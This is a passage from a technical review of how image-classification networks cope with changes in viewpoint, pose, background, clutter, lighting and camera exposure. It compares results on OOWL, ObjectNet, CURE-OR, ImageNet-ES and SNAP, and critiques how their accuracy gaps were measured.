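| ImageNet | 29.6% | 52.8% | 23.2 |
| Drone photographs from the front | 18.0% | 36.3% | 18.3 |
| Drone photographs from all eight sides | 12.9% | 20.9% | 8.0 |

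(The main paper prints 26.3% for the first figure, but the results for the three networks in the *Supplementary Material* average 29.6%.)

Camera shake affects both kinds of pair, so the last column is the better estimate of the effect of changing the view. For the ImageNet networks, it is 23 points, or 0.61 in probit units. Large changes of viewpoint therefore lower accuracy on photographs even when nobody has searched for bad views, at least for these older networks.

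The second row is the closest photographic match to Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with networks trained on renders in a single pose. Their fine-tuned networks lost 50 points when the pose changed, while the networks in the second row lost 18. Rendering may explain part of the difference, but the rendered test also had 101 orientations instead of eight, and nobody had removed the pairs that people found hard to match.

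Symmetrical objects such as bottles, lamps and bowls caused fewer errors than telephones, radios and model trains. This matches the rendered results, in which ResNet-18 did better on a tennis ball than on a drill.

### Small changes without a search

The rendered searches had found errors after rotations of about 10°. OOWL can't test rotations that small because its views are 45° apart. Its only small changes come from camera shake, which combines slight movement with blur and exposure changes.

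Even so, the ImageNet networks got 29.6% of the camera-shake photographs wrong. In the supplement's results for pairs that people took to be the same image, the error rate was still 25.4%. So the networks also make errors after small changes in real photographs, even when no one searches for the worst case.

As with the rendered searches, a network can have such an error rate without being especially sensitive to small changes. If it mislabels 30% of all front views at random, it will mislabel a second photograph from the same stop 30% of the time.

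Ho and colleagues also ran a very small search, choosing whichever of five photographs was most likely to fool the network:

| Change | Correct on a random photograph | Correct on the worst of five |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shake | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| New view | 47.2% | 33.0% |

Searching only five candidates raised the error rate after camera shake from about 26% to 49%, so searches make networks look worse on photographs, as they do on renders. But if errors were independent across photographs, a network would get all five right only 22% of the time after camera shake (0.737⁵) and 2% after a new view (0.472⁵). The actual figures are much higher, so the errors must be concentrated on certain objects, while networks recognise others from almost any side.

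The photographs therefore support a weaker version of the rendered claim, that correctly labelled photographs often have a mislabelled neighbour. These results don't show that nearly all of them do, or that the errors come from the slight change of viewpoint rather than from blur. A longer search over sharp photographs taken a few degrees apart would be a fairer test.

Leung and colleagues report a larger effect of viewpoint, with recognition falling by more than 50 points between the front view and the worst view. However, they defined "front" as the view on which the networks did best for each category, which exaggerates the drop. In the paired test, the researchers chose the front view by eye.

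### Training on drone photographs and renders

Training on drone photographs reduced the errors after a new view from 52.8% to 20.9%. Training on front views alone gave about half of that improvement, which suggests that both the look of the drone pictures and the angle had been causing errors. The rest came from adding the other seven sides, though this also made the training set eight times as large.

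Ho and colleagues tried using software to blur, recolour and slightly rotate the ImageNet training images, and to add small distortions designed to fool the network, but the error rate after a new view stayed between 51% and 55%.

Renders didn't help either. When Leung and colleagues added rendered views from ModelNet, a collection of 3D models, to the ImageNet photographs of eight categories, accuracy on the drone photographs fell. Adding the front-view drone photographs instead raised it by at least 20 points. Better renders might have helped, since HDNet learned to recognise photographed objects from renders of carefully reconstructed rooms.

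Networks fine-tuned on drone photographs also did better on ALOI, the older turntable collection, reaching 71% accuracy compared with 55% for networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. The varied views could explain this, but so could the similar setting, since ALOI and OOWL both show objects alone in a studio.

In their last experiments, Leung and colleagues kept the training set at 11,040 drone photographs, which showed either 16 objects per category from one side or two objects per category from all eight. For more than half the categories, training on two objects worked at least as well as training on 16. In the Toybox experiments, by contrast, adding objects helped much more than adding views. The results probably differ because the Toybox networks were tested on ImageNet photographs, which mostly show an object's usual side, while the OOWL networks were tested on all eight sides.

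## ObjectNet: household objects photographed in instructed poses and rooms

ObjectNet shows household objects in people's own homes, many of them tipped over or upside down, whereas OOWL shows objects in a studio and only from around their sides. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (*ObjectNet*, 2019) collected the pictures through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Networks that did well on ImageNet did far worse on these photographs, and the researchers estimated how much the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint each mattered. ObjectNet is therefore well suited to checking the rendered sweeps that tip objects over, although it can't isolate a factor as cleanly as the renders can.

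### Instructions for the photographers

Each worker saw ten object names and chose an object they had at home. A phone app then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45°) and one of 50 rotations.

Rotations were difficult to explain because a picture of a sample chair would have encouraged workers to pick similar chairs. The researchers instead showed a box with its faces labeled as sides of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the object's usual pose to the required one, and the box then stayed on the camera screen as a guide. Workers could match the rotation to within about 20°.

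Workers took 95,824 pictures, and the researchers rejected about 48% of them. In 23% of cases, workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object, and 20% came from workplaces where many people would have used the same backgrounds. The remaining 50,000 pictures cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the pictures to adjust a network. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide so that researchers can recognise it if it turns up in another collection.

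### What random assignment allows

The app randomly chose a new room, rotation and viewpoint for each ObjectNet photograph, so the dataset doesn't show the same chair in every pose. There are 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 possible combinations, but an average class has only about 160 photographs, so most combinations never occur in it.

Averages are still informative because the app chose the room at random, independently of the rotation. Chairs in kitchens should be tipped over about as often as chairs in bedrooms, so if a network does worse in kitchens, rotation is unlikely to be the reason. Chance roughly balances the differences between groups of patients in drug trials in the same way.

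However, researchers can't use ObjectNet to follow one object from a pose the network recognises to one it doesn't. They therefore can't measure with it how far an object must turn before the network fails, or check the results of searches for small harmful changes in rendered images. ObjectNet also lacks 3D models of its objects to render for comparison.

Randomisation balances only what the app assigned. Each room has its own lighting and clutter, so "background" combines room, lighting and clutter. Workers also had to hold some objects that wouldn't balance upside down, so hands may appear more often in some rotations than in others, as they do in Toybox. One of the paper's published NeurIPS 2019 reviews raises this problem and also criticises the lack of controls for clutter and partly hidden objects. The labels record the rotation that the app requested, but Barbu and colleagues warn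 that the actual rotations are less uniform because some objects are harder to pose than others.

### The fall from ImageNet to ObjectNet

The researchers tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The drop was about as large when an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. Newer networks did better on both collections, but the accuracy gap hardly changed.

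ResNet-152 labelled 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. A fall of 40 to 45 points from ImageNet implies that it scored roughly 70% there, a drop of about 1.1 in probit units. The change of view in OOWL caused a drop of 0.61, but those photographs came from one studio, whereas ImageNet's web photographs also differ from ObjectNet's in their cameras, lighting and choice of objects.

Accidental viewpoints can't explain much of the fall in accuracy. Seven people who were asked which objects were present in the ObjectNet pictures were right about 95% of the time. The pictures they consistently got wrong showed either unusual examples of an object or views that hid its shape.

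To see whether the overall look of the pictures was to blame, Barbu and colleagues made a single exception to their own licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them:

| ObjectNet photographs per class used in training | Accuracy on the shared classes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

On 11 other collections, training on eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. The researchers conclude that ObjectNet is hard because of its varied poses and rooms, not because of how the pictures look. That is reasonable up to a point, but training on 16 pictures per class still recovered 16 points, more than a third of the fall. Retraining only the last layer also leaves the network's features unchanged, so it is a weak test of what the network could learn from such pictures.

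### Gaps by room, rotation and viewpoint

Barbu and colleagues also report gaps of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint, all for ResNet-152 without any training on ObjectNet. These figures are now commonly used to describe how much each factor matters, so it is worth checking closely how they were calculated.

Let a(c, s) be the accuracy on class c in setting s, for example on mugs in bedrooms. For each class, the researchers ranked the settings from the highest accuracy to the lowest. They then averaged the accuracies at each rank over the 113 classes and compared the top rank with the bottom one:

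gap = mean over classes of [highest a(c, s) − lowest a(c, s)]

Ranking the settings separately for each class can reveal effects that a simple average for each room would hide. For example, a network might do best on mugs in kitchens and on pillows in bedrooms. But the method also produces a gap when the factor has no effect, because one room will always come out best by chance.

Each class has 160 photographs, or about 40 per room. If the true accuracy were 29% in every room, the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. By chance alone, the highest of the four would exceed the lowest by about two standard deviations on average, or 15 points, which is as large as the reported gap between backgrounds. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the three viewpoints. Both figures are somewhat too high, because chance matters less for classes that the network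 almost always gets wrong, such as plates, where accuracy was under 5%, but the background gap could still be mostly noise.

With 50 rotations, each class has only about three photographs per rotation. The best and worst of so many tiny groups would differ by far more than 20 points, so the researchers presumably merged neighbouring rotations. They don't explain how, so it is impossible to estimate how much of this gap is due to chance.

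A better method would be to find the best and worst settings for each class in half of the photographs, then measure the gap between them in the other half. A factor with no effect would give an average gap of about zero.

The same problem affects Barbu and colleagues' claim that accuracy mostly returns to the ImageNet level if one keeps only the better-performing conditions. A NeurIPS reviewer considered this result crucial because it would rule out lighting or some other uncontrolled property as the main cause of the drop. But choosing the conditions with the highest accuracy guarantees an improvement, and the researchers don't say how large it was. The gaps between conditions suggest a partial recovery. If average accuracy lies about midway between the best and worst settings, moving to the best setting of all three factors would gain half of 15 + 20 + 15, or 25 points. The remaining 15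 to 20 points of the drop would have to be recovered through favourable conditions reinforcing each other, or by chance.

### Cropping the pictures

Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, whereas ObjectNet pictures often contain several. Barbu and colleagues describe many of ObjectNet's backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, but Ali Borji thought clutter was a serious problem. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), he drew a box around the labelled object in each of ObjectNet's 18,574 photographs from the classes it shares with ImageNet, then tested six networks on the contents of the boxes alone.

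Accuracy on the cropped pictures was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original study and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on the full pictures, where the networks had scored lower than Barbu and colleagues reported. Borji suggests that the original study may have combined a network's answers to several altered copies of each picture, which tends to raise accuracy. The gain of 20 to 30 points is the fairer measure of cropping, because the same code processed both versions. Depending on the estimate, cropping recovers between about a quarter and two thirds of the fall in accuracy from ImageNet. Borji concludes that accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

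Some classes benefited much more than others. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% on full pictures to 70% on crops.

Cropping makes the object larger as well as removing clutter, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to clutter. Networks resize every picture to a fixed number of pixels, and a banana that filled a tenth of the picture may fill most of the crop. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, raised the accuracy of most of their models on ObjectNet by choosing a better resolution for the test pictures, without removing anything from them. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that objects in ObjectNet tend to be near the centre of the picture and that zooming in by the right amount can improve classifiers' accuracy.

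Clutter can also make a sensible answer count as an error. If a picture labelled "mug" also shows a keyboard, a network that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong only because the label names the mug. Such errors are weak evidence of how well the network recognises mugs, and cropping the picture removes many of them.

The remaining 15 points may also be an underestimate, since Borji compared cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet ones. In a separate test on ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a ResNet-18 trained and tested on full pictures scored 66.9%, and one trained and tested on crops scored 78%. Cropping would probably raise ImageNet scores too, but by less, because its objects are already prominent.

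Later results support both parts of Borji's conclusion. Borji first reported the effect of cropping in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), and a revised version of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) repeated the test with newer networks. These networks were also more accurate on the cropped pictures, and the trend across models was the same as on the full pictures. Clutter therefore lowers the scores without much changing which networks score best.

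But clutter is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) tested two object detectors, which find and name every object in a scene and so should cope with clutter. Their average precision, a score that combines finding and naming, fell by more than half from COCO to ObjectNet, from 51.2 to 23.9 for one detector and from 49.1 to 20.3 for the other. Some of this drop may be because the two collections contain different objects.

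While drawing the boxes, Borji also noticed wrong labels, objects in very dim light, and containers that a person could identify only by reading the packaging. Many other objects were recognisable only after careful examination. The 95% figure for people comes from a different task, in which they said what was present in the whole scene, so it may not apply to the cropped objects.

### The same question on renders

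In a 2023 study, Abbas and Deny used renders to change an object's pose without changing the specimen, the room or the camera. They placed 17 objects on three backgrounds (two that suited the object and one plain grey) and turned them about one of three axes at a time, making an image every 2° for a total of 27,540. Across 38 networks, accuracy fell by between 14.5 and 45.5 points relative to accuracy on objects within 10° of upright. The smallest drop was for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained on 300 million images.

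The fall of 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet is near the top of this range, roughly as expected if pose was an important cause among several. But the two sets of objects have little in common. Abbas and Deny used mostly vehicles and furniture, selected because ResNet-50 recognised them when upright, whereas ObjectNet contains whatever the workers owned. ResNet-50 recognised one of the rendered objects, a park bench, with over 90% accuracy when it was upright, while ResNet-152 recognised only three of the benches in ObjectNet, according to Borji. Some of that difference must exist even when the benches are upright.

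In the renders, all 38 networks did worst at 90° when the object turned out of the picture plane. At that angle, the object may point straight at the camera and hide its shape. But most networks did only slightly better when the object rotated within the picture plane, like a clock hand, which hides nothing, so hidden shape can't be the main cause. ObjectNet's published gaps can't show whether networks do worst at 90°, because ranking the rotations separately for each class discards the angle.

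Abbas and Deny also tested whether matching the background to the object's pose matters. They compared turning only the object with turning the whole picture. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright. The strongest ones did better when the background turned too, and they also improved when plain grey replaced the natural scenes. Abbas and Deny think weaker networks use the upright background as evidence, while the mismatch between an upright scene and a tipped object causes errors in stronger ones.

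Many ObjectNet photographs show a rotated object, such as a tipped chair, in an upright room. This mismatch probably doesn't explain why the networks Borji tested improved when most of the background was removed. All six were older networks, which would be expected to benefit from an upright background. Object size and clutter are more likely reasons.

ObjectNet also changes several things at once, and Abbas and Deny measured what happens then. They turned objects about all three axes and changed their size as well, which lowered accuracy by between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted the result well for most networks:

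accuracy with both changes ≈ accuracy after rotation × accuracy after resizing

If a network gets 70% of turned objects and 80% of resized ones right, multiplying the two rates suggests it should get about 56% right when both change. By the same rule, three changes that each lower accuracy to 80% would together lower it to 51%. A fall of 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet could therefore come from several smaller effects combined.

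### People given less time

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that people would avoid some, but not all, of the strongest network's errors. The network confused a cannon at 90° with a harp, which a person probably wouldn't do. It also mistook a hammerhead shark with its head out of view for another kind of shark, a mistake anyone might make.

The follow-up experiment by Ollikka and colleagues tested this properly. Besides the test with unlimited time, the researchers showed the renders briefly, followed by flickering coloured noise to interrupt any further processing, before the two possible names appeared:

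| Viewer | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |

At 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly as the networks on turned objects, but the networks' errors agreed with each other much more than with people's. The similar scores therefore don't mean that a hurried person sees the way a network does.

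The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because another network, EfficientNet, had already mislabelled nearly half of the turned images. On those, the five networks averaged 54.2%, close to guessing. On turned images that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, they averaged 80.0%, while people with unlimited time were still almost perfect. The networks therefore do worse than people on ordinary turned objects, but by less than the overall score suggests.

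The need for extra time also fits Borji's impression that many ObjectNet pictures require careful examination. An object in an unusual pose can take longer to recognise but still be recognisable.

### Cut-out objects and the order of the networks

SI-Score, which Djolonga and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their tests on ObjectNet, falls between renders and photographs. The researchers cut 614 objects out of real photographs and pasted them onto 867 backgrounds without prominent objects. This gave 611,608 images that vary three factors:

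- size, from 1% to 100% of the picture
- location, on a grid of 21 by 21 positions
- rotation within the picture plane, in steps of 20°

SI-Score's objects are flat cut-outs, so it can't show a chair from behind or from above. Its rotations match only one of the ways an ObjectNet worker might turn a chair.

On the cut-outs, networks trained on more images were less sensitive to all three factors, and the larger of two ResNets was less sensitive than the smaller one. More training data and larger networks also reduced errors on ObjectNet's photographs. On the rendered poses, the networks with the smallest drops had trained on very large collections.

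It is still unclear whether individual networks rank in the same order on SI-Score and ObjectNet. Djolonga and colleagues found that 39 models ranked very similarly on ObjectNet and several other robustness tests, but they did not include SI-Score. Similar rankings would be weak evidence, because a network that is better at recognising objects in general will tend to do better on every test. After the researchers accounted for ImageNet accuracy, the tests distinguished the models much less.

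The ranking of models on SI-Score may itself change with object size. In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) compared two versions of ResNet-50 that differ in how they rescale the activity of their neurons. One was more accurate on small objects, and the other on objects that filled at least 40% of the picture. Which version did better on ObjectNet could therefore depend on how close the workers stood to the objects they photographed.

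Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy aren't always more robust either. CLIP's accuracy varied less with the object's location than a ResNet-50's, even though the ResNet-50 scored over 10 points higher on ImageNet. Yung and colleagues measured each model against its own best score because they were wary of reading too much into absolute accuracies on artificial images. This is sensible, but it prevents a direct comparison between their results and the raw scores from ObjectNet.

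### Scores of newer models

The large difference between ImageNet and ObjectNet has since disappeared for the strongest models. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces a family of image models from Meta, gives zero-shot scores on both collections:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet, shared classes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core B | 78.4% | 71.9% | 6.5 |
| PE-core L | 83.5% | 84.7% | −1.2 |
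| PE-core G | 85.4% | 88.2% | −2.8 |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 78.2% | 73.6% | 4.6 |
| SigLIP2-L/16 | 83.1% | 84.4% | −1.3 |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 85.0% | 88.0% | −3.0 |
| DFN-H+ | 84.3% | 79.6% | 4.7 |

In both model families with three sizes, the smallest model still scores about five or six points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the largest scores higher. DFN-H+ nearly matches SigLIP2-g-opt on ImageNet but is 8.4 points behind it on ObjectNet, so ObjectNet accuracy depends on more than model size and ImageNet accuracy.

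The drop can be negative even if unusual poses are still harder than usual ones, because the two scores cover different classes. The ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, including many similar breeds of dog, while the ObjectNet scores cover only the classes that the two collections share. If the models also had only those labels to choose from, the ObjectNet test was easier still. Barbu and colleagues used the same classes on both sides, so their drops of 40 to 45 points are not strictly comparable with the new ones. ObjectNet accuracy itself has clearly improved, from 29% for ResNet-152 to 88.2% for PE-core G.

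Varied training images are a plausible reason. PE-core G was first trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images, which must include many more tipped chairs and untidy bedrooms than ImageNet. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised its accuracy by 1.1 points on ObjectNet but only 0.2 on ImageNet. Videos often show an object from several sides, so this fits the finding from rendered images that varied views help. But the videos also had more detailed captions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the views.

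These appear to be the most recent published scores that allow a direct comparison with ImageNet. Researchers still use ObjectNet, for example in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a paper on protecting models against deliberately altered images.

A high score on ObjectNet doesn't guarantee that a model recognizes objects in every pose. Ollikka and colleagues tested SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, on rendered objects. It chose the right name for 98.0% of upright objects and 84.0% of turned ones, a drop of 14 points even though it had only two names to choose from. *Perception Encoder* reports that two versions of SigLIP scored only 5.5 and 1.2 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Rendering may have made the turned objects harder to recognize, and so may the deliberate selection of images that had fooled EfficientNet. ObjectNet's average also includes many photographs of objects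 in fairly ordinary poses.

Nobody seems to have recalculated the accuracy gaps by room, rotation and viewpoint for a current model, and they could still be substantial. PE-core G gets 11.8% of the ObjectNet pictures wrong. If all these errors were in the third of the pictures taken from above, its accuracy would be about 65% from that viewpoint and 100% from the other two. The labels for all three factors are public, so researchers could measure the gaps without taking new photographs, provided they chose which settings to compare before looking at the scores.

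## CURE-OR and ImageNet-ES: changing the background, the light and the camera

In ObjectNet, the room, its lighting and the object all change from one photograph to the next, so its 15-point background gap doesn't isolate the effect of the background. CURE-OR and ImageNet-ES keep the object or picture the same and change what surrounds it or how the camera records it. They are therefore a better test of the findings from rendered images that backgrounds lower accuracy and that lighting matters less than pose.

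### Photographs and software in CURE-OR

Temel and colleagues photographed CURE-OR's 100 objects in a studio, in front of a white backdrop, a printed picture of a kitchen or one of a living room. They then photographed them in a real living room and a real office. In each place, the cameras recorded the front, back, left side, right side and top of each object. Three phones, a webcam and a Nikon DSLR stood side by side on one bar, so their views differed slightly.

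Software made 79 altered versions of each photograph. The "underexposed" ones are finished images that were darkened, so they lack the noise that a real sensor adds in poor light. Three people chose the strength of each alteration, and they could hardly recognise the objects at the strongest level. Amazon's recognition service scored below 1% on the worst of these images, but we can learn little from that about real cameras.

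The follow-up by Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2019), in *Object Recognition Under Multifarious Conditions*, sorts the results by the photographed conditions. It covers Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision, two commercial services that return a list of labels for a picture. An answer counted as correct if a right label was among the top five. The two services agreed on the main order:

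| Factor | Highest accuracy | Middle | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | white | printed kitchen and living room | real living room and office |
| Orientation | front | back and sides | top |
| Camera | Nikon DSLR and webcam | | the three phones |

Temel and colleagues conclude that background can matter as much as orientation and that the choice of camera matters little. In the rendered sweep by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, pose lowered accuracy about twice as much as background did. CURE-OR tests pose less severely, because four of its five orientations show the object from around its sides.

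The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare because the published plots mostly describe degraded images. They show accuracy for each kind of software alteration and an average over all of them. Across the original and altered colour images, Amazon's service scored 25.8% and Microsoft's 5.7%, even though the researchers had picked 23 objects that each service recognised fairly well. When accuracy is that low, changing the background can't lower it by many points, so the order of the conditions is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

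As in ObjectNet, correct labels for other things in the picture may also count as errors. This is more likely in a real office, where furniture could fill a service's top five labels, than against a white backdrop, where there is nothing else to label.

### Printed backdrops and real rooms

Rendered tests often place an object in front of a flat picture, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. CURE-OR's printed backdrops are the nearest photographic equivalent, and they were easier for both services than the real rooms. The 2018 study left the real rooms out of one analysis because recognition differed so much between them and the studio.

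Temel and colleagues suggest that the printed backdrops were out of focus, which made the object stand out. But the studio also had its own lamps, real rooms have furniture at different distances, and the backdrops did not show the rooms used for the real photographs. Even the two living rooms, the closest pair, differ in light, layout and contents.

If flatness itself makes a background easier, rendered tests that use pictures as backgrounds may underestimate the effect of a real room. This isn't certain, because an object pasted onto a picture may also float above the ground or have shading that doesn't match the scene, problems that a photographed object doesn't have. A direct test would be to photograph an object in a room, then photograph it under the same lamps in front of a printed picture of that room.

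Busy scenes are harder than plain ones in the photographs, as with the rendered mug in *3DB*, but neither result separates the effect of clutter from that of misleading objects.

In the follow-up, the researchers also tested whether the change in an image's features predicts the loss of accuracy. For 25 combinations of background and camera, they measured how much the photographs differed from a reference image of the object's front against white. They used eight descriptions of the image, from colour histograms to VGG network features, and ten distance measures. The best VGG measure had a rank correlation of 0.94 with accuracy for each service, so backgrounds that changed the network's features more also caused more errors.

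In the orientation test, the best correlation was again 0.94 for Amazon's service but only 0.71 for Microsoft's. The 0.71 is weak evidence, because the test had only 15 groups of images and the best of 80 unrelated measures would reach about 0.7 by chance. The evidence for Amazon's service is stronger because nearly all the VGG measures did well.

### Photographing a screen

Lighting is the light that falls on the object, while exposure is how much of that light the camera collects and amplifies. If a lamp dims to half its strength, keeping the shutter open twice as long makes the picture about as bright as before. But no camera setting can undo a change in the lamp's direction, because that moves the shadows and highlights.

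*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 ImageNet pictures shown on a large screen in a dark room. The researchers photographed each picture with two ceiling lamps on and again with them off. Under each lighting condition, they took five photographs with automatic exposure. They also varied the shutter time, the lens opening (aperture) and the amplification of the sensor's signal (ISO), in 27 combinations for the test pictures and 64 for the rest.

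Eleven models labelled the test pictures, choosing among 200 categories. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
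| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the best camera setting, photographing the screen lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only six points, so most of its 54-point drop under automatic exposure came from the exposure. With the lamps on, ResNet-50's accuracy was 79.0% over the best five settings and 4.5% over the worst five. Larger models trained on more pictures lost much less accuracy.

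The ceiling lamps affected accuracy far less than the camera settings did. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points across models. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 34.4% to 30.0%, or 0.12 in probit units. With fixed camera settings, the largest difference between lamps on and off at any setting was 18.2 points.

These small differences are poor evidence for the claim from rendered images that lighting matters little, because a screen produces its own light. A lamp can add glare and wash out the colours, but it doesn't move the shadow beside a mug in the picture. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss how light interacts with solid objects.

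### Training on software-made changes

The same study tested whether altering training pictures with software prepares a network for real changes in light and exposure. The researchers fine-tuned versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures and tested them on ImageNet-ES and on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions added by software. Every version also used ordinary cropping, resizing and flipping.

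| Additional training material | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Simple colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Photographs from ImageNet-ES | 51.8% | 55.8% |

DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort pictures more heavily, raised accuracy on the software corruptions by about six points and slightly lowered it on the photographs. A network can therefore improve on artificial blur and noise without improving on real photographs. This is a good reason not to treat CURE-OR's 79 altered versions as a substitute for photographs taken under different conditions.

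But the result doesn't show that heavy augmentation never helps, since the fine-tuning pictures came from only 1,000 originals. Among the ready-made models the study compared, a ResNet-50 trained with the same two methods scored 61.4% across the manual settings, against 50.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. That model was also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, so its advantage may come from the extra pictures. The six-point gain from training on ImageNet-ES photographs is also hard to interpret, because the training and test photographs came from the same screen and room.

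### Photographing prints

Prints test lighting better than a screen does because their brightness depends on the lamps. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, printed the 1,000 test pictures on plastic sheets and photographed them under six combinations of a left and a right lamp. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 images. Twelve models averaged 34.2% accuracy on these images with automatic exposure, compared with 59.8% on photographs of the screen and 90.7% on the original pictures.

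Later results suggest that the fall of more than 56 points came from the camera settings rather than the lighting, even though the pictures no longer glowed. Baek and colleagues also tested Lens, a method that photographs a scene with several settings and keeps the image that gives the model's highest confidence score. Once the exposure suited the network, changing the lamps had little effect. With Lens, one version of ResNet-50 scored between 63.9% and 66.5% under three of the lamp combinations.

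In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the collection with 20 of its pictures. They used one lamp at five strengths and varied the size of the print and the camera's zoom. The table gives average accuracy over twelve model configurations. The last column uses the best manual exposure for each picture and model, chosen afterwards with knowledge of the right answers.

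| Photographs of the 20 pictures | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best exposure for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, as released | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Enlarging the prints, most of which were only about 2 centimetres wide, to 13 centimetres raised accuracy by 32 points. A network that fails on a tiny, coarse print may fail because of the print rather than the light, so we can't use the drop in accuracy from the original pictures to ImageNet-ES Diverse to measure the effect of lighting.

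The first two rows of the table differ by 25 points with automatic exposure but by only about five with the best exposure for each picture. Poor print quality should have lowered the scores in both columns, so poor automatic exposure more likely explains what went wrong in the released images. Yuan and colleagues think the camera may have set its exposure for the large white sheet and left the small picture too dark, but they also list the printing, lamps and camera as possible causes. Lens beat automatic exposure by 21 points on the released images but had no advantage on the new ones.

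The test is small, with only twenty pictures, though every row uses the same ones. Even the best of these photographs don't solve the main problem, because a print is flat. A lamp on the left brightens the left side of the print but doesn't move the shadows in the picture.

### Solid objects in bright and dim light

In *SNAP*, the largest recent test on solid objects, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) arranged backpacks, cups, keyboards and other everyday things into 100 scenes on a grey cloth. They took 37,558 photographs at two light levels, 1,000 lux (roughly an overcast day) and 10 lux (roughly twilight). The objects lay in ordinary poses, and the lamps stayed on either side of the table.

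The photographs cover hundreds of camera settings, which the researchers compared using the exposure value:

EV = log₂(*N*² / *t*) − log₂(ISO / 100)

Here *t* is the shutter time in seconds and *N* is the f-number, which is larger for a smaller lens opening. Each step up in EV halves the brightness of the image. The best exposure was at an EV of 11 in the bright light and 5 in the dim light. At f/8 and ISO 100, these correspond to shutter times of about 1/30 of a second and 2 seconds, and the two photographs look nearly the same.

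All 23 classifiers were most accurate on photographs within about two steps of the best exposure. In this range, eight of the top ten matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy fell when the images were too bright and fell more when they were too dark. The largest models remained surprisingly accurate in these conditions, and one ConvNeXt trained on two billion captioned pictures stayed above 70% on images that were nearly black or nearly white.

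The drop may occur because the training photographs include few badly exposed ones. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined camera records from 13 large collections and found that most of the pictures were taken with automatic settings, which tend to prevent bad exposure. Tipped chairs are similarly rare in training photographs, but an extreme exposure can also destroy information, as an accidental viewpoint does. In a separate test, 43 people saw each image for a fifth of a second and answered questions about the type and number of objects. They did no better than chance on the darkest images, but did better than nearly all the tested models on overexposed ones.

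SNAP also contains sets of photographs that show one scene at the same exposure but with different camera settings, and often in different light. These images look almost identical, yet even the top five classifiers gave inconsistent answers on nearly 10% of the sets. The true figure is probably higher. The researchers counted a set as inconsistent if the standard deviation of the scores was larger than their mean. If a model gets a share *p* of the images right, this ratio is:

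√(*p*(1 − *p*)) / *p* = √((1 − *p*) / *p*)

It exceeds 1 only when *p* is below one half, so a set on which the model is right 60% of the time doesn't count. The finding resembles what Madan and colleagues found in their searches of rendered images, where small changes to the light caused errors, but these failures appeared without a search. The change could also come from sensor noise or a slightly different focus, so the finding doesn't show that the light was responsible.

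### Lighting effects still missing from photographs

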